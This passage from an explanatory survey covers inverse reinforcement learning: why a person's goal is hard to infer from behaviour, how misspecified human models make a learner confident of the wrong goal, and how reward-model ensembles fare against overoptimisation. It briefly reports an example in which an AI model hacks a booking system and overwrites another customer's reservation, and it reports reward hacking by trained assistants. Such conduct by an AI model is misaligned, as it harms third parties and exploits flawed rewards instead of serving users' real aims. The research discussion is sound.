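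The environments must differ in ways that separate present from future reward. If they are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the person's behaviour can become large errors in the inferred reward. The number of environments the learner needs depends on whether it can choose them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives an algorithm for a learner that can choose any environment, and the number it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

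In practice, choices are more limited and demonstrations take time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gave a learner 100 small random mazes and let it choose where to watch a simulated expert. By choosing the mazes where it had the most left to learn, it did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that cycled through the mazes did after 100. Many of the mazes it chose had no solution. When walls cut off every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that it values all the ordinary squares equally.

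Villin and colleagues also prove that when a new environment depends on a part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, an error remains that more demonstrations cannot reduce. Their learner was also given the expert's noise level, which nobody knows for a real person.

### Bob and his planner

*How* rational someone is matters at least as much as how noisy she is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which is whatever turns her reward into behaviour, including all her biases. Her policy is then

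$$\pi = p(R)$$

The learner observes a policy $\pi$ and tries to infer the reward $R$ behind it, without knowing the planner $p$ that turns $R$ into $\pi$. Every reward is consistent with the observed policy, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$.

Three accounts of Bob the smoker fit everything he does:

- Bob is rational, and his reward is 1 for doing whatever he in fact does and 0 for anything else.
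- Bob is anti-rational. His reward is the negative of that one, and he always picks the action that is worst by his own lights.
- Bob has a reward of zero and a fixed habit of acting as he does.

The anti-rational trick works for any account, including the true one. Negating the reward and making the planner minimise it instead of maximising it leaves the behaviour unchanged. Watching Bob in more environments helped with the towels, but it doesn't help here, because both accounts predict the same choices in those environments too.

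A wrong guess here could do great harm, because a machine that maximises the negative of what Bob wants will make things as bad for him as it can. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that no cautious policy avoids this risk. A policy's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy. Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward that fits Bob's behaviour makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret.

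When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. For any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward produces Bob's policy, so no such pair can have a description much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each of the three accounts above adds only a few lines of code to that shortest description, so all three are close to the simplest possible. Counting the program's running time as well doesn't change this.

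The true account is probably longer. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the size of every such bias. Writing it would also require settling what counts as a bias, and people disagree about that across cultures and even with their own earlier answers. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that the true account is longer as a conjecture and admit that their case for it is mostly qualitative. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the true account is very short.

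Without the conjecture, a preference for simplicity might still favour the true explanation over the one based on habit, but not over the true explanation's mirror image, which is only two minus signs longer.

### What could break the tie

People infer each other's goals all the time, and they often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that they could not have learned from observing behaviour alone. A machine would also need some of these assumptions to infer people's goals.

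One possible way to tell goals apart is to look at how a decision is made. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls against a very confident opponent. She may want to win money and infer from her cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter the opponent by losing and infer from his confidence that she probably will. These two rewards are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. If she were a computer program, we could check whether the code uses the cards or the opponent's confidence. This works only if we know what each variable stands for, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

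Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two other assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, each combined with the assumption that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. The first is that her planning is close to optimal. The second is that the learner is given her reward in some of the tasks, so it can learn her biases there and use them to interpret her behaviour in the rest.

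The experiment used random 14-by-14 grids with a reward or penalty on seven squares. Twelve simulated demonstrators moved around these grids. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some over- or underestimated the chance of slipping. Half of them also chose their moves partly at random. Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner and trained it on 8,000 demonstrations. They then measured how much of the maximum true reward an agent would earn by planning for the inferred reward. They also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves in grids with the same rewards but different walls.

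| What the learner does | True reward earned, average of all demonstrators | Moves predicted correctly, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimal choices | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learns biases from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learns biases and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learns both together, without that start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

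The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. When nothing constrained the planner towards rationality, the network made the best predictions but learned almost nothing about the goal. A developer who judged only by predictions would have chosen it over the others.

Learning the biases did better on average than either fixed assumption, but the neural network planned inaccurately. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation, they recovered 98.1% of the reward from the optimal demonstrator, against 86.9% for the network that had learned from known rewards. But the exact calculation recovered only 8.7% from the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, because accurate planning doesn't remove the need to know how the person chooses.

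A bias can help a learner infer what a person values, if the learner knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so her choice doesn't show which one is. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so a learner that knows she is optimistic can tell which one it is.

Assuming that Bob plans near-optimally rules out his mirror image, who always does his worst. It also rules out the habit, but only if the assumption covers how Bob's planner would act under other rewards, because a habit, unlike a good planner, would not change with the reward. If the learner checked only how much reward Bob loses, the habit would pass, because Bob cannot lose any when the reward is zero.

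Assuming that Bob plans near-optimally does not rule out the account in which he wants to do exactly what he does, because that account makes him perfectly rational. Ruling it out requires limiting what can count as a goal. Shah and colleagues did this by making the reward depend only on the square the agent is in, not on the move it makes. Even with such a limit, the assumption would not settle whether Bob values smoking or is addicted, since he could be sensible about most things in either case.

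Tasks with known rewards could settle that if they showed how addiction affects Bob's choices. But someone has to say what Bob wanted in those tasks, and his behaviour can't confirm it. The tasks also have to resemble the ones where the learner must infer the reward. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. Their experiments used only simulated demonstrators whose biases stayed the same across tasks.

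## How a wrong model of human behaviour distorts the inferred goal

A learner with the wrong model of human behaviour can rule out the true goal and settle on a false one, whereas partial identifiability leaves the true goal among several candidates. The model is *misspecified* when the process that produced the behaviour is not among those the learner considers. Some misspecification is unavoidable, since nobody has a complete model of how people act.

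### Four things to get wrong about a person

Steinhardt and Evans describe how a model of a person can be wrong about what she can do, what she knows and what she is planning. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe how it can also be wrong about which options she considers.

If a learner's model wrongly includes an action that a person could not have taken, the learner may infer that she prefers not to take it. A woman who always takes the stairs because the lift is broken would seem to prefer the stairs. It can also be unclear what counts as an action. If someone attacks a pilot and he hits back by reflex, a program that treats the reflex as a choice will infer something about his values from it.

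A learner can infer the wrong goal when it misjudges what a person knows or remembers. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted a walk, not a drink. Similarly, a learner that doesn't allow for forgetting might infer that someone who keeps forgetting his passwords likes resetting them.

People who judge a machine's work can lack information about what it did. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, imagines a user who asks an AI model to book a table at a full restaurant. The model hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees only that she has a reservation and gives a thumbs up. If the learner treats this as approval of everything the model did, it will learn to reward the hack.

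Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A learner that understood her plan perfectly would score 100%, but one that got small details wrong could score below 99%, worse than the wrong theory. The available data also often make plans hard to see. For example, websites record a student reading course notes far more often than they record the exam or job that the reading was for.

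### The peanuts she didn't notice

Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts, but its packaging is dull and she doesn't notice it. If a robot's model of her assumes that she considered both packets, the robot will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

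The error comes from the *choice set*, the options the learner thinks the person chose from. The Boltzmann formula weighs the chosen option against every option in this set. Suppose the packet she prefers is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0, with $\beta=2$. If the robot thinks she considered both, her purchase multiplies the odds that she prefers the flashy packet by 7.4, as a left turn did for the café. If the robot knows she saw only one packet, the set contains only that packet, and the probability of choosing it is 1 whatever she likes. The robot then learns nothing about her preference from the purchase.

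Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by how the set of options the learner assumes differs from the person's actual set, and by whether the best option was available to the person. They leave out cases where the person chooses something outside the assumed set, because that choice would show the learner that its assumption was wrong, and it could then fall back on a safe default.

The experiments tested each class of error on four grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in her choice set, and a robot inferred from it how much she cared about lava and about time. Regret is the true reward lost compared with a robot that knew her real choice set, so negative regret means the error happened to help.

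| Learner's choice set | Was the best option available to the person? | Usual effect on the learner's confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | Too confident | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | Too unsure | −0.04 |
| Some options missing, others wrongly included | Yes | Too confident | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | Too unsure | 0.228 |
| Some options missing, others wrongly included | No | No clear pattern | 2.059 |

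The median regret was zero in every class, so most of the errors did no harm. The average in the last row is high because of a few cases with very large regret, the worst at 24.7. In one case, the person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed a different set of options, which left out the route she had rejected and included shorter routes with less lava. Her route was the worst in that set, so the robot concluded that she preferred longer routes with more lava.

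Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large choice set, because that makes the disastrous class of error less likely. This wouldn't help in the peanut example, where the robot's choice set is already too large. They also tested a bias meant to be realistic, in which the person considers only routes that end at the goal, even though a route that stops elsewhere would avoid the lava. That error caused a loss of 0.666. The main experiment used random choice sets, so its averages don't measure how often disasters would result from the options real people overlook.

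### Which mistakes leave the goal intact

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out mathematically which errors a learner can afford. They treat a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward into a policy. The person has the true reward $R^*$ and acts according to model $g$, while the learner assumes model $f$. With unlimited data, the learner arrives at a reward $R_h$ that explains what it saw:

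$$f(R_h)=g(R^*)$$

The model $f$ is *robust* to $g$ if $R_h$ is always equivalent to $R^*$. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The stricter one requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order, and the looser one requires only that they have the same best policies.

A learner that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification under either standard. It treats whatever the person does as optimal, so if she acts suboptimally, it infers a reward whose optimal policies differ from those of her true reward.

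Boltzmann rationality does better, but under the stricter standard the only error it tolerates is a wrong noise level $\beta$. If the person's $\beta$ is 2 and the learner assumes 1, the learner infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The choice of $\beta$ strongly affected the odds after three turns at the junction, but it doesn't affect the final ranking if the learner can watch forever.

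Under the looser standard, a learner can assume Boltzmann rationality for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. For example, if someone picks the best action 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random, the learner would misjudge how much better that action is but would still identify it as the best. This covers many kinds of mistakes, but not a systematic bias that makes a worse action the most common one, such as Bob smoking when he would be better off not smoking.

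Hardly any behavioural model tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition function, even under the looser standard. As long as actions have some effect on what happens next, the result for the discount factor covers every model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, which includes all the standard models. Yet researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and studies of how people discount the future produce a wide range of estimates.

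### A small error in the discount factor

Suppose someone is indifferent between 10 now and a prize in three steps. If her discount factor is 0.9, the prize is worth $10/0.9^3$, or 13.7, to her. If the factor is 0.99, the prize is worth only 10.3. A learner that wrongly assumes 0.99 would undervalue the prize by a quarter, and would give her something worth 12 instead.

The error shrinks as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one. A learner that assumes 0.91 would value the prize at 13.3, which is nearly right. The 2023 theorems require exact equivalence, so this small error still counts as a failure, as do much larger ones. Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a similar ranking of policies.

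Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that it need not. They first needed a way to measure how different two rewards are. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because a reward and its double rank policies identically but can be far apart, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. They use a measure called the STARC distance, which takes three steps:

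1. For each reward, consider every version of it that potential shaping and S′-redistribution can produce, and take the smallest (the one with the lowest sum of squares).
2. Divide each result by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

A STARC distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. The distance between an ordinary reward and one under which all policies are equally good is 0.5. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward instead of the other loses little.

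Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the worst-case distance between the inferred reward and the true one is at least 0.5.

A shaping term cancels at only one discount factor. Suppose a walker can go home directly or through a tunnel, and we change her reward by adding 900 for entering the tunnel and subtracting 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If her discount factor is 0.9, the 1,000 counts as 900 when she decides whether to enter, so the changes cancel and she behaves as before, whatever her original reward. At 0.91 it counts as 910, so the tunnel is worth 10 less than before. If the tunnel was originally better by 5, she would now take the direct route.

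Bringing the discount factors closer together doesn't help, because the shaping term can be made larger to compensate. With a reward of 900,000 for entering the tunnel and a penalty of 1,000,000 for leaving it, even a learner's discount factor of 0.9001 makes the tunnel worse by 100. Adding and subtracting such a term gives two rewards that produce the same behaviour in the walker but are almost opposite under the learner's discount factor. Because the behaviour is the same, the learner must infer the same reward in both cases. The two rewards are almost 1 apart, so the inferred reward must be about 0.5 or more away from at least one of them.

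The same result holds for the transition function because, as the cotton and silk towels illustrated, two rewards can have the same average under one transition function and very different averages under another. If a learner is wrong about how often a pinch works on the towel it sees someone fold, it can't tell which of the two rewards that person has.

Small errors in observing behaviour can also have large effects. If someone barely prefers tea to coffee and chooses it 50.1% of the time, a slight error in the data could make this 49.9% and reverse the inferred preference. This reversal matters little because the person hardly cares which drink they get, but Skalse and Abate show that the problem remains even if the learner considers only rewards of a fixed size.

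### Are the worst cases likely?

A single pair of rewards is enough to make a model fail these tests, even if people are unlikely to have such rewards, such as a gain of 900,000 for entering a tunnel and a loss of 1,000,000 for leaving it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that they analyse the worst case. They note that limiting the rewards a learner considers can remove the counterexamples, but the true reward must be among those that remain. For example, if only a single step ever earns a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best.

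Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, but they first prove a negative result. They study a learner that picks the reward parameters $\tilde\theta$ under which the observed actions are most probable. When actions can take any value in a continuous range, a person can behave almost exactly as the learner assumes, and the squared error in the inferred parameters can still exceed half of its largest possible value.

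Hong and colleagues construct such a person by giving her an extreme fondness for exactly the actions in the learner's data. Suppose she picks a number between 0 and 1, and her true reward favours numbers near 0, but she greatly overrates a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly changes, but if the learner's data happen to include her picking 1, the learner infers that she likes high numbers. Hong and colleagues regard this case as contrived and unlikely in practice.

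They then prove that, under certain conditions, a better behavioural model guarantees a smaller limit on the expected error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\theta^*$ denotes the true parameters, $\pi^*$ is the person's actual behaviour, and $\tilde\pi$ is the behaviour the learner's model predicts for those parameters. The right-hand side averages the difference between $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ over the situations the person encounters. Halving this average halves the limit on the squared error.

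The main condition is *strong log-concavity*. The logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, must curve downwards everywhere by at least an amount set by $c$. Roughly, if raising a parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample, a grid of nine squares where moving up is best when the parameter is low or high but not in between.

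They also derive a limit on the difference in behaviour when the discount factor is wrong. This limit shrinks in proportion to the error, but it can be far too loose to be informative. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, it allows a difference of 400.

Skalse and Abate criticise the result for measuring error by the plain distance between parameters, assuming that a single reward fits the data best, and leaving open whether strong log-concavity usually holds. Strong log-concavity fails for any learner that considers all the shaped versions of a reward, because shaping leaves every action's probability unchanged. The log-probability is therefore flat in the direction of shaping and can't curve downwards as the condition requires.

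The two sets of theorems are compatible because they apply to different learners. A learner that considers every possible reward can go badly wrong after a tiny modelling error. A learner that is given the form of the reward and estimates only a few parameters may be much safer. That safety depends on the designer having chosen the right form, so misspecification is still a risk.

Hong and colleagues tested learners of the safer kind, with only one unknown number to infer. On three small grids, that number was the reward for reaching a goal. The simulated people either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future, and the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the bias. The error also grew this way in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the learner inferred the position of the landing pad.

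Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these players, then changed the learner's model of the player in stages from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as the model improved, with no sign of sudden, catastrophic errors. This is encouraging evidence about real human mistakes, but a learner that infers only the landing pad's position cannot infer the shaping terms that cause the worst failures.

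### Biases that help, if the learner knows about them

An irrational person can be easier to learn from than a rational one, as with the optimist who risked the hole. *Human irrationality* tests this more widely by changing one part of how a simulated person plans, such as how far ahead she looks or how likely she thinks good outcomes are. In small random problems, every type of bias but one had some strength at which a learner that knew about the bias did better than it would have by learning from a perfectly rational person.

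A simulated driving task shows how short-sighted planning can reveal more about a person's goal. The learner had to infer which of four rewards a driver had, each with a different weight on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four rewards, so her behaviour revealed almost nothing about which one she had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if her reward put enough weight on speed. Watching her raised the probability assigned to the true reward from 25%, which is chance, to about 50% on average.

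The paper even suggests training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, which would help the robot only if it had an accurate model of their short-sightedness.

Without such a model, the same biases greatly harm inference. A learner that assumed biased people were Boltzmann-rational sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one case, a short-sighted person on a grid walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is beyond her planning horizon. A learner that assumes she considered both rewards infers that she values the nearby one nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

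The learner didn't need a perfect model to avoid this. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias did better than one that used the Boltzmann assumption, even if it had the strength of the bias wrong. It also did better when it knew that a person was short-sighted but assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness, such as a low discount factor instead of a fixed planning limit. But these learners chose among at most 64 candidate rewards, so they too had little room to make the extreme errors that Skalse and Abate describe.

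## How a learner becomes certain of the wrong goal

Three left turns gave odds of 403 to 1 that the walker at the junction wanted the café. Suppose she really wants the park, but the road to it is closed on slightly more than half of all days, and on those days she turns left, so that overall she turns left 60% of the time. The learner has no information about the closures and compares only two hypotheses: either she wants the café and turns left 88% of the time, or she wants the park and turns left 12% of the time.

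Neither theory fits her turns well, but the café fits them better. Each left turn multiplies the odds for the café by $e^2$, and each right turn divides them by the same number. Six left turns and four right turns in ten days give odds of 55 to 1. After thirty days at the same rate, the odds are about 163,000 to 1. The learner's best guess is no more accurate than on the first day, but the learner now has almost no reason to ask her where she wants to go.

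### The closest hypothesis wins

The statistician Robert Berk proved an early version of the general result in 1966. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended this kind of result to very flexible models. If the process that produced the data is not among the learner's hypotheses, the learner's probabilities still concentrate, and they do so around the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth:

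$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0\,\Vert\,P_h)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_0}\left(\log\frac{P_0(x)}{P_h(x)}\right)$$

Here $P_0$ is the true process, $P_h$ is what hypothesis $h$ predicts, and $x$ is an observation. The divergence is small when the hypothesis gives high probability to what actually happens. In the walker example, it is about 0.25 for the café theory and 0.65 for the park theory. The log odds in favor of the café theory therefore grow by the difference, 0.4, per day on average.

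This formula compares predictions of behaviour, so goals affect the result only through those predictions. The closest hypothesis can therefore have the wrong goal, even when one with the right goal is available, as it was here.

A learner with a wrong model can still become certain of the right goal. Kleijn and van der Vaart describe fitting a curve to noisy measurements while wrongly assuming that the noise is normally distributed. Under their conditions, the learner still finds the right curve. A wrong noise level in the Boltzmann model also does no harm to the final ranking of policies. The danger comes from errors that a false goal can compensate for, such as the missing road closures.

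The theorem assumes that observations are drawn independently from a single distribution, but a person's successive actions usually are not. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which concentration needs more assumptions than one might expect, and offers only a preliminary extension to data that are not identically distributed. For most IRL data, the theorem is therefore only a guide to what will happen.

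Partial identifiability alone leaves a learner unsure which theory of Bob's smoking is true. If the learner's model is also misspecified, one theory can fit better because of the model's errors, whether or not it is true. Even a tiny difference in fit adds up with every observation, so the learner can become certain of the wrong theory.

With little data, a wrong model can also leave a learner less sure than it should be. In the lava experiment where the person considered only routes that end at the goal, Freedman and colleagues found that the robot's beliefs were more spread out than the correct ones, and that the robot still lost reward.

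### Nine days to finish a paper

Steinhardt and Evans simulated a learner that watches a woman called Alice, who has nine days to complete a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which carries a penalty of 1, or waits, which carries none. If she finishes by the deadline, she later receives a reward $R$, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. Alice waits for eight days and does the task on the ninth. The learner has to infer $R$, which is how much she cares about the paper.

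A perfectly rational Alice gains nothing by delaying, so she would work on the first day if $R$ was worth the effort, and otherwise never. Real people put off things they care about, and one common explanation is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward drops steeply over the first few days of delay and more gently after that.

Suppose Alice values doing some work at $-1$ and the reward for it, which arrives three days later, at 5. She divides the value of anything $d$ days away by $1+d$. Working today is worth $-1+5/4$, or 0.25. Working tomorrow is worth $-1/2+5/5$, or 0.5, so she waits. The next day she makes the same calculation and waits again. On the last day she can't wait any longer, so she works, because 0.25 is better than nothing. Someone with an ordinary discount factor would never put the work off this way, because delay shrinks both values by the same proportion.

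Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of Alice. One assumed that she chooses optimally apart from random noise, which is the usual assumption in IRL. The other allowed that she might be a hyperbolic discounter. Both models inferred $R$ and the amount of noise, and the second also inferred how strongly she discounts.

After Alice had delayed for six days, the noisy-optimal model assigned a very high probability to her not caring enough about the paper to do the work. The model that allowed for discounting never assigned this a high probability, because discounting could also explain the delay. Steinhardt and Evans note that a longer deadline would have widened the gap between the two models' estimates.

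Six days can be enough to make a learner confident of the wrong answer. Suppose it thinks that someone who cares waits on any given day with probability 0.2, and someone who doesn't care waits with probability 0.8. Each day of waiting then multiplies the odds that Alice doesn't care by 4. Six days multiply them by $4^6$, or 4,096, so even a learner that began at 100 to 1 in favour of her caring would end at about 41 to 1 against it.

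The learner wrongly counts the six days as six separate pieces of evidence. They all have the same cause, Alice's habit of putting things off, so someone who knew about the habit would learn very little from the second day after seeing the first.

On the ninth day Alice finishes the paper, and the noisy-optimal model's estimate of $R$ jumps back almost to where it started. Without noise, Alice would have worked at once or not at all, so the model now attributes the whole sequence to a high level of noise. Nearly random choices contain almost no information about what she wants, which leaves the estimate close to the prior. The model is no longer confident in the wrong goal, but it still hasn't inferred that Alice wanted to finish the paper, even though she finished it.

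The learner could revise its conclusion only because the noise level could change. In the simple calculation the probabilities are fixed, so after eight days of waiting and one of work, the odds are still 16,384 to 1 that she doesn't care. In either case, the correction comes too late if the assistant cleared the paper from her calendar on day six.

### Ninety-nine dull days

A person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100 is a harder case. Even after the learner sees the person reach the goal, the misleading evidence from the first 99 days outweighs the revealing evidence from the last.

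Suppose the theory that she enjoys boring tasks assigns a probability of 0.99 to what she does on each of the 99 dull days, but only 0.01 to what she does on day 100. A rival theory has the right goal but is vague about her daily routine, so it assigns 0.9 to what she does on each of the 100 days. Day 100 favours the right goal by a factor of 90, but each dull day favours the wrong one by a factor of 1.1, for a combined factor of about 12,500. The learner ends with odds of roughly 139 to 1 that she enjoys boring tasks.

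Steinhardt and Evans raise an objection to their own example. Someone studying for an exam goes back over weak topics and stops when the material is familiar, and a learner that understood the goal could predict such details better than one that didn't. They think this is reasonable but note that a similar expectation failed in language modelling. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees of nested phrases, yet the language models that best predicted the next word mostly treated text as a plain sequence. Modelling the nesting introduced errors that outweighed its benefits, because the nesting affected too few words.

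The wrong goal would eventually produce bad predictions too. If a shortcut to the person's real goal appeared, the learner would expect her to ignore it and carry on with the boring task. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as this one, but a designer would first have to know which predictions those are.

### Confidence that comes from the arithmetic

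A learner with a good model of people can still become too certain if it takes shortcuts in the calculation. The crudest shortcut is to keep only the best-fitting reward. The best of a thousand candidates may have a probability of only 1%, but a learner that discards the other 999 will optimise it as if it were certain.

Variational methods, which replace the true distribution over rewards with a simpler one, tend to make it too narrow. The usual versions penalise the simpler distribution heavily for covering very improbable rewards, but much less for leaving out plausible ones. Suppose the evidence shows fairly precisely how much better the café is than the park, but not how good either of them is. The two values then rise and fall together, with a correlation of, say, 0.9. If both follow bell curves and the approximation treats them as independent, its standard deviation for each will be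 only 44% of the true one. The learner becomes overconfident about how good the two places are overall, which is the part of the reward that behaviour reveals least.

Neural networks are usually too large for either method to be practical in full, so developers often train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty.

### When all the reward models agree

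Coste, Anwar and colleagues report some of the most encouraging results for this approach in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used a language model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trained groups of five much smaller reward models on its preferences. The models in each group had the same training data and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the examples. In some runs, Coste and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among people.

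*Overoptimisation* occurs when the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. One test for this generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and picked the one with the highest score. With mislabelled data, averaging the five reward models' scores led to overoptimisation. Taking the lowest score prevented it, as did subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models. With reinforcement learning, these two methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

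Disagreement was therefore informative in this setting. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, obtained less reassuring results with preferences from real people. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, giving 25 for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when used to pick the best of 16 answers, two reward models built on different language models selected different answers more than half the time in two of the tasks.

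Ensembles of reward models built on different language models did better than ensembles built on a single one. In one summarization test, a larger reward model scored the summary selected using the more varied ensemble higher than the original system's summary 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the less varied ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model.

Some errors remained because every member of the ensemble made them. About 8% of the assistant's answers in the human data were lists, and people preferred those answers no more often than they rejected them. After the assistant was trained against the ensemble, about half of its answers were lists. Summarization models trained for quality doubled the length of their summaries, and those trained for factual accuracy came to write short summaries that left out numbers.

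Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimisation pushes the language model towards outputs far from that data. They expect several other ways of estimating a network's uncertainty could fail similarly.

The algebra behind this is short. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider $J$ judges, which can be reward models or language models that score answers. In the simplest case, each judge's error is a shared part $c$ plus an independent part $u_j$ of its own. Then

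$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}(\text{disagreement})=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Adding judges shrinks the second part of the average error but doesn't change $c$, and the disagreement among judges doesn't depend on $c$. If every judge gives an answer 7 points, the answer may be worth 7, or it may be worth 4 and every judge overrates it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone are not enough to tell these cases apart.

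In Afrin and Shihab's tests on real models, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. If the judges' errors are equally large, this implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between them, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge looks like an error that all four share. In a separate test on school maths problems, five judges selected correct answers slightly more often than one did, but no method tested for combining their scores, including one that penalised disagreement, clearly beat a plain average.

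*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple, 2026) proves a result that closely resembles the one about posteriors. It considers an ensemble of reward models that come independently from the same training process. As the ensemble grows, the performance of a system optimised for the average score converges to that of a system optimised for the process's *expected* reward model, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models. This is the right target if the expected reward model is unbiased, but otherwise a larger ensemble only brings the system closer to the biased result.

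Some methods assume that this won't happen. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers an action's score when an ensemble of value estimates disagrees or when human ratings vary. It explicitly assumes that measured uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be. This assumption is reasonable when only one network scores a strange answer highly, but it fails for the lists that all of Eisenstein and colleagues' models scored highly.

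### A robot that can't explain a push

Having every hypothesis explain the person's behaviour badly might be a better sign of trouble than disagreement among the hypotheses. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that checks for this. It uses the Boltzmann model and infers the noise parameter $\beta$ together with the goal. If some goal makes the person's behaviour look sensible, the inferred $\beta$ is high. If her behaviour looks random under every goal, $\beta$ is low for all of them, and the robot can ask for clarification or decline to learn from the behaviour.

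Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's candidate goals gave different weights to moving efficiently, staying close to the table and staying away from a laptop. When they avoided the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led the robot to the right goal with high confidence. None of the candidate goals included keeping the cup away from a person's body. When people demonstrated this, the robot spread its probability over all the candidate goals, with low confidence.

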